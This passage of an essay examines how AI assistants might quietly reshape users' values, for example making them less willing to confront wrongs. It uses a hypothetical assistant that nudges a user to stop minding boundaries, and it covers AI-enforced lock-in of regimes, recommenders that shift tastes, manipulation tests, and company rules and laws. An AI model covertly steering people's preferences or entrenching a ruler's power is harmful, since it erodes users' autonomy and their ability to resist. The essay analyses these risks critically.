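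A third reply is that people would be dominated, but the security might be worth it. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues against Sparrow that being dominated by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad". Many religious believers think that they already live under an all-powerful God and don't feel wronged by it. Children live under their parents' power too, and most are better off for it. But children normally outgrow this dependence, whereas the political argument concerns people who never would. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Anyone who agrees to that needs to know whether they could later get out of it.

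### Resistance without violence

A supporter of pacification can point out that resistance doesn't require violence. Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* describes how the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as the violent ones.

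Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extends the data to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Another 16% of nonviolent campaigns and 12% of violent ones had limited success. Both methods have since become less effective. From 2010 to 2019, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and only 8% of violent ones did. Organisers may sometimes take up arms because peaceful methods look hopeless, which would exaggerate the difference in success rates, but Chenoweth reports that the difference remains after accounting for the regime's type, repression and military strength.

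Nonviolent campaigns tend to win by attracting so many people that the government loses its supporters. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and sanctions led many white business owners to support the movement against apartheid. Violence often weakens such campaigns, because it gives the government an excuse for a crackdown. Governments sometimes infiltrate peaceful movements to divide them or provoke them into fighting. People who are less aggressive and less hostile towards other groups might therefore be better at resisting a government.

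A peaceable people would still need to be willing to confront wrongs. Chenoweth defines nonviolent resistance as a method in which unarmed people "confront an adversary", and doing so is dangerous. According to Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Mass killings happened in 23% of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68% of violent ones. The Serbian soldiers also had to be willing to disobey their officers. So removing people's whole appetite for conflict would probably leave them unable to resist, while removing only their aggression might not.

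A fairly small drop in people's willingness to confront could badly weaken protest movements. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the country's population. Suppose that willingness to confront follows a bell curve and that the people who joined were the most willing. If everyone's willingness fell by half a standard deviation, only about 0.8% would still be willing to join. Most people would never have joined anyway, so their lives would look much the same. The calculation is crude, because people are also more likely to join a protest when others do. By the same reasoning, a similar fall in aggression would greatly reduce the number of extremely aggressive people, which is a point in favor of pacification.

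AI could weaken resistance even if nobody's motives changed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can't be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal. Robot soldiers wouldn't refuse to shoot, and strikes would achieve less if machines did the work. Courage might then no longer help a population resist. People's willingness to confront their government would matter most earlier, while they could still refuse to let it build such an army.

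### What Ruth and Owen could still object to

Suppose Ruth and Owen discover that the assistant's maker has been passing their private conversations to the property company that wants their gardens. If they found out after the survey or the argument about legal costs, both would probably be furious. They might even join forces against the company, although it could try to prevent this by telling each of them that the other was to blame. They would be easy to divide because they already dislike each other.

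Under option (c), they might not be angry. The assistant has spent months teaching them that boundaries aren't worth minding, and privacy is a boundary too. Ruth might read the news, feel a little sad and ask the assistant what to cook for dinner. She could still cancel the service, but she would see no reason to.

The effect of option (d) would depend on what the treatment took away. If it took away only Owen's rages and Ruth's dislike of his family, they could see a lawyer together and would work together better than before. If it took away their readiness to confront wrongs, they might mind the wrong very much and still be unable to confront the company. They might then ask Ruth's sister to complain for them, which would work if she hadn't had the treatment too.

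The sister's role suggests that people who had lost the will to confront others might someday want it back. Gentle people hire lawyers and pay for police because they see that someone has to stand up to criminals. A peaceable population that began to suffer could calmly decide that it needed tougher people. It would be much less likely to do so if its rulers kept it comfortable.

### How the change could become permanent

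Lock-in here means losing the motives or institutions that people would need to reverse a choice. If only one is lost, the other may help to restore it. *Position*, a 2026 paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, describes research suggesting that values and institutions reinforce each other. A timid generation might learn to complain again by using free courts and a free press, and brave citizens can rebuild courts that a tyrant has closed. Recovery would be hardest if people lost both the motives and the institutions.

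Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would make extreme lock-in technically possible. Institutions run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. Whenever the AGI's successors learned something new, they could be checked against the original to make sure their goals hadn't drifted.

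MacAskill also expects that a future dictator's subjects would sincerely support the regime, because someone would have designed them to. The regime would not need to watch people it knew would never rebel. Some preferences could make people resist changing them, such as a wish to obey a religious teacher combined with a wish to keep wanting to obey. Rulers would not need permanent control at the start. If they could secure power for 10 years, they might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40.

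Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a sceptical reply to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, says that values could become permanent only if a single power took over everywhere. Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI improving itself explosively, which he doubts will happen. His objection also applies to pacification. If some countries stayed warlike, they could conquer the peaceable ones or frighten them into changing back. So losing the appetite for conflict would probably be permanent only if nearly everyone lost it, or if some power protected the peaceable from everyone else.

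Assistants could also slow changes in values without any dictator. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose circumstances keep changing. Each person's values adapt, but her assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her, which is always slightly out of date. For one person in steadily changing circumstances, the number of time steps by which her values lag behind is

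(α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from her circumstances. With w at 0.05 and no pull, she is 20 steps behind. If α and λ are both 0.1, she is 40 steps behind, and if α rises to 0.4, she is 100 steps behind. The assistant's picture is only 10 steps behind her in every case, so it seems to suit her equally well and she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Faster updating reduces her lag, from 40 steps to 24 if λ rises to 0.5 while α stays at 0.1.

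In this model, a pull towards the past keeps people's existing values in place, so it would slow both the loss of the will to confront and its recovery. The greater danger is that assistants might first make people timid and then keep them that way when a new tyrant appeared. But this pull is an assumption of the model, and nobody has tested it on people over a period of years.

Real conversations provide a little evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studied a large collection of chats with language models and found that the range of concepts in them shrank around the release of some new model versions. The paper treats this as partial support for the idea that people and models can trap each other in shared false beliefs. But a narrower range of concepts is far short of a permanent change in what people want.

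### The cost of leaving people as they are

Keeping the appetite for conflict also does harm. Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). That total excludes ordinary murders. The year was one of the deadliest since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and the war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people.

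If a treatment could prevent half of these deaths, delaying it for ten years to check that it left people able to resist would lead to about 1.2 million more deaths at the 2025 rate. Anyone who recommends caution has to accept those deaths or show that the treatment would save far fewer people.

A treatment that made people more peaceable might save lives, depending on who received it. About 76,500 of the dead were civilians killed in one-sided violence, including massacres after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Making those civilians more peaceable would have saved hardly any of them. If Ukrainians had been unwilling to fight, many soldiers on both sides might still be alive, but Russia would probably rule far more of the country, and occupations kill people too. The treatment would save the most lives if it reached the people who start wars and order massacres,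 but they are the least likely to volunteer for it.

Making people more peaceable could do permanent harm, but so could leaving them prone to violence, since a war could kill everyone or leave a dictator in control of the world. Nobody has good estimates of either risk. Some critics may say that a permanent loss of freedom would outweigh any number of deaths, because it would affect everyone who ever lived afterwards. But that reasoning would forbid saving millions of people now if there were the slightest chance of a permanent loss later.

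AI might also prevent some wars without changing anyone's character. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into all their military and police AIs, so that neither side could break it. This would address one of the main causes of war that Fearon identifies, the fear that a rival will break a bargain. Each country would need a way to inspect the other's systems, which isn't yet possible. Such a treaty could also entrench an unfair settlement, but the two countries could limit it to a term of, say, 20 years, after which people who still had the will to object could refuse to renew it.

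## How unwanted preference change could be detected and limited

People can refuse to give up the will to object only if someone notices that they are losing it. Suppose a survey scores Ruth's readiness to stand up for herself at 8 out of 10, and at 6 after three years of using the assistant daily. The drop alone doesn't show that the assistant changed her, because she is also three years older and Owen may have stopped shouting. If her score would have fallen to 6.5 anyway, the assistant accounts for only half a point. A before-and-after survey could also miss a large effect of the assistant, as it would if her score stayed at 8 when she would otherwise have mellowed to 5.

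So the relevant comparison is with how Ruth would have developed without the assistant. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can compare users with similar people who don't use an assistant. This gets harder as AI spreads, because the few people who still avoid it may be unusually stubborn, and even they read AI-written text. It is also unclear what "without the assistant" should mean. Kanwal and Tran suggest that this depends on the setting, and that in education the right comparison might be with a human tutor.

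### Workable substitutes

One substitute is to take a system away from some of its users at random. Kanwal and Tran cite a trial that did this with Facebook before the 2018 American elections. People who lost access followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. But removing a system may not undo the change it caused, as the experiment with X's algorithm showed. A trial that took Ruth's assistant away for a month might find no effect because the change persisted without it.

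Companies could avoid this problem by giving each new version of an assistant to a random half of users first and surveying the values of both halves. They already run such comparisons to see which version people like. With hundreds of millions of users, they could detect shifts far too small for a university study to find. The comparison would miss any effect on values that the versions share.

Repeated surveys of values can cover people who use different assistants or none. They can show that people in a country are becoming less willing to complain, but not why, since a recession or a new government could have the same effect. People may also start to interpret the answer options differently. If Ruth became calmer, she might still call herself "very ready" to stand up for herself because she now counts a polite letter as a confrontation. This shift is less likely to distort her answer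 if the survey asks what she did the last time someone overcharged her.

When users are asked later whether they approve of a change, the change itself may have produced their approval. Ruth could reduce this problem by writing down, before she starts, which changes she would welcome and which she would want someone to warn her about. A year later, she and her sister could compare the list with what had happened. Ruth could still approve of a change she had wanted to be warned about, but the list would give her reason to explain why her view had changed.

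Audits of chat logs, like Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, can reveal flattery, pressure and people handing over decisions. They are less suited to finding omissions, because each conversation may look fine even if the assistant never mentions Ruth's legal rights. An auditor could instead send the assistant a thousand invented boundary disputes, count how often it mentions the right to go to court, and then do the same with disputes about unpaid wages. A large gap would suggest a bias that no single chat reveals, though it wouldn't show that anyone's values had changed.

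### Penalising change during training

Developers could also try to predict a system's influence before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on records of what users had been shown and what they chose. They used it to estimate how users' tastes were changing and to predict how those tastes would change under a new recommender.

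To judge those changes, the researchers needed examples of change they considered fairly safe. They used two: keeping the original tastes, and developing whatever tastes a person would acquire from a random feed, which they called "natural" shifts. They then rewarded the recommender for choosing items that would appeal to the user as she was, as she had been at the start, and as she would have become with the random feed. These are the average scores over 1,000 simulated runs:

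| Recommender | Appeal to current tastes | Appeal to original tastes | Appeal to "natural" tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pleased the users it had changed but served content they would have disliked before the change. The penalty largely corrected this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might be unwilling to accept.

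All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them so that a recommender would gain by changing their tastes. The forecasts also overrated the recommender that most needed checking. When it was trained entirely on the forecasting model, its predicted total was 7.17, but its true total was 3.36. The forecasts still ranked the penalised system higher, so they could help a developer choose between the two, but they would be a poor guide to whether either was safe.

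The method would be harder to apply to Ruth's assistant. A random feed roughly approximates having no recommender, but an assistant that gave random answers would be useless. The penalty also depends on how much different versions of Ruth would like what the system gives her. If the assistant mostly gives her recipes that every version of her would enjoy, her attachment to boundaries could fade without affecting the penalty.

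### Removing the reason to influence people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train a system to ignore any reward it would gain by changing people's preferences. They don't try to say which preferences are good or to keep preferences constant.

In one example, an agent is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can take the long way, which earns 1 point, or push the person into the river and take the short path, which earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. Under the new method, the agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. In Ruth's case, the assistant would calculate next month's ratings as if its remarks couldn't make her any calmer, so it would have no reason to make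 those remarks to raise its ratings.

An agent trained this way could still change a person's preferences by accident. In a simulation of article recommendations, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The training method slowed but didn't stop this drift, and it didn't make the recommendations much less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. The agent will also take advantage of a change it didn't seek, so if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent will take the short path.

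Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people face influences from many directions. These beliefs would be less stable if most of those influences came from a few similar assistants. Their method also needs a forecast of how people would change by default, as do some of the eight training targets that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024.

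### Making preference change part of alignment

Two proposals from 2026 assume that assistants will influence people and set out ways to control that influence. One, by Kanwal and Tran, would let a system improve someone's well-being only within five limits. The system shouldn't set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, leave them regretting the result, move them too far from how they would otherwise have developed, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

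The third limit applies most directly to option (c). Kanwal and Tran cap the gap between Ruth with the assistant and Ruth without it at any moment, and also cap the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose her readiness to stand up for herself would have stayed at 8 but falls by 0.25 a month. After a year the gap is 3, and the sum of the monthly gaps is

0.25 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 19.5

The gap would exceed a cap of 2 in the ninth month, and the sum would exceed a cap of 15 in the eleventh. Such caps could catch a change too slow to show up in any one conversation. But Kanwal and Tran don't say where to set the caps, and nobody has yet tested the scheme on people.

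They also admit that comparing people with how they would have developed on their own isn't enough when that development already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Intervention may then be needed to protect people's agency. This exception could easily remove the limit on pacifying people, since a reformer could argue that the appetite for conflict leads to violence.

Tomašev and colleagues worry more about assistants that hold people to their old values. They propose an assistant that pulls a person less strongly toward her old values when she is out of step with changed circumstances, and updates its picture of her faster. In their simulations, this helped people adapt after a sudden shock. But the assistant has to know which values suit the new circumstances, and the model assumes that it does. If everyone around Ruth had become timid, the assistant might conclude that she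 should become timid too. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions only where this is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat this as a warning sign. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code but doesn't want to learn programming.

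The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda. It counts selective emphasis and leaving out relevant viewpoints as possible ways of steering, so the rule covers an assistant that deliberately keeps quiet about Ruth's legal rights. It also tells the assistant to support users' relationships with other people, even if those users treat it as a companion.

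Both documents clearly rule out a planned version of option (c). An unplanned version is harder to rule out, because a model that has picked up a habit of rewarding calm remarks may have no agenda and nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing. The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models do behave. A company's rules also influence users. When Tomašev and colleagues added a developer's values to their model, those values drew different groups of users towards one another even if the groups had little contact.

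### What Google's tests measure

Google treats manipulation as a possible severe risk as well as a matter of good behaviour. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model would need extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, and doing so could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls this level exploratory. It tests models before their first public release and sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches the level.

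The framework classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors". That might cover a property company that paid to make thousands of owners more receptive, but not an assistant that drifted into option (c) during training. When deciding whether to release a model, Google may also consider whether rivals' models are equally capable and less well protected, because its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning makes some sense for a weapon recipe already available elsewhere, but it is less reassuring for a gradual change in values, to which every company could contribute a little.

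Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation by having 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with it or read cards slanted towards one side. The model always had a covert goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained manipulative cues when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they did not.

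On policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to estimate influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less success, though the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so a company can't safely assume that results from one country hold in another.

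This research used short conversations and measured beliefs and choices, not lasting values. The comparison group read slanted cards, so the results show what a conversation adds to one-sided information, not the conversation's whole effect. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to test influence on deeply held personal beliefs. She defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. By that definition, changing Ruth would not count as harmful manipulation if it left her better off.

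Outside tests can check what a company says about its own models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for things like joining extremist groups when asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. The test measures willingness to persuade on request, so it is weak evidence about influence that nobody asked for. Other companies have also begun to assess manipulation, including xAI, whose *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it alongside cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

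### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

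The Act covers distortion that a system causes, even if distortion isn't its objective. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. Unintended change can therefore still fall under the ban, though the guidelines exclude lawful persuasion.

The requirement of significant harm is the greater obstacle. Under option (c), Ruth loses at most a metre of garden and feels better than before. She may just not call the surveyor, without ever making an identifiable decision. The Act recognises that harm can build up over time and can fall on a group, so a regulator could try to add up small losses across millions of users. But it would need evidence that the system had caused them, and contented users would be unlikely to complain. If the property company used the assistant to buy Ruth's house for half its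 value, the case would be much easier to make.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Operators must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that provision. Ruth is an adult who knows she is using software, so the law would hardly affect her.

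Each rule would treat the neighbours' options roughly as follows. Option (c) appears twice because intention matters so much.

| Rule | (a) Survey | (b) Argument about costs | (c) Planned | (c) Unplanned | (d) Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Allows | Allows if honest | Forbids | Probably forbids, but Claude may not notice | Allows honest advice |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allows | Allows if balanced | Forbids | Unclear | Allows honest advice |
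| Google's framework | Allows | Allows | Caught only if harm could be severe | Not covered as misuse | Allows unless part of severe misuse |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Allows | Allows | Forbids if significant harm is likely | Covered in principle, but hard to prove | Allows lawful treatment with consent |
| California's chatbot law | Allows | Allows | Mostly misses | Mostly misses | Mostly misses |

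The company documents cover more than the laws do, but companies can rewrite them. The laws are harder to change, but they apply only once there is harm that a regulator can recognise. Neither does much to limit a slow, pleasant change that nobody planned.

### Whether strict limits would do more harm

Critics can object that the obvious safeguard, limiting any large influence on what people want, would block some of the most useful things an assistant could do. If Owen asks for help with his temper and it falls from 8 to 3, that drop of 5 exceeds the cap of 2 that protected Ruth. A good teacher can also leave pupils caring about things they had never heard of, and a successful mediator may leave both sides wanting less than they did when they arrived.

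The simplest reply is to treat requested changes differently. The AI Act already does something similar by allowing lawful psychological treatment with a person's consent. Owen could let the programme change his temper by more than the ordinary limit but keep that limit for everything else, so that it couldn't also make him stop caring about being cheated. Mediation can work the same way, since human mediators also generally need both sides to agree to take part. This means an assistant couldn't reconcile neighbours against their will, and some feuds that secret influence could have ended would continue.

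Strict limits could also keep present values from changing. Tomašev and colleagues model a society in which institutions adapt to people's values and people adapt to institutions. If both adapt equally fast and AI assistants don't pull people towards their old values, society changes at half the speed that new technology and other outside pressures would otherwise produce. The fraction falls to a third if assistants pull as strongly as they update their picture of people's values, and to a sixth if the pull is four times as strong. An assistant that tried to keep Ruth exactly as she is could therefore help to slow change for everyone else.

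Basing limits on how people would have developed without the AI avoids some of this, because the baseline changes as they do. But if the baseline is forecast from Ruth's past behaviour, it may not account for her reading a book that changes her mind. The assistant might then treat her new view as an error to correct. It would be safer to limit only the assistant's influence on her, and leave her free to change in other ways.

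Regulators could also focus on what companies train their assistants to maximise. None of the rules in the table directly prevents a company from training an assistant to maximise how satisfied its users are a year later. A regulator could require companies to disclose such targets and to survey the values of randomly chosen users before and after major releases. These requirements would not restrict Owen's therapist or the village mediator, and the surveys could detect a slow change even if every user was happy with it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the change was unwanted, and preferably some of the people involved would never have used the assistant.
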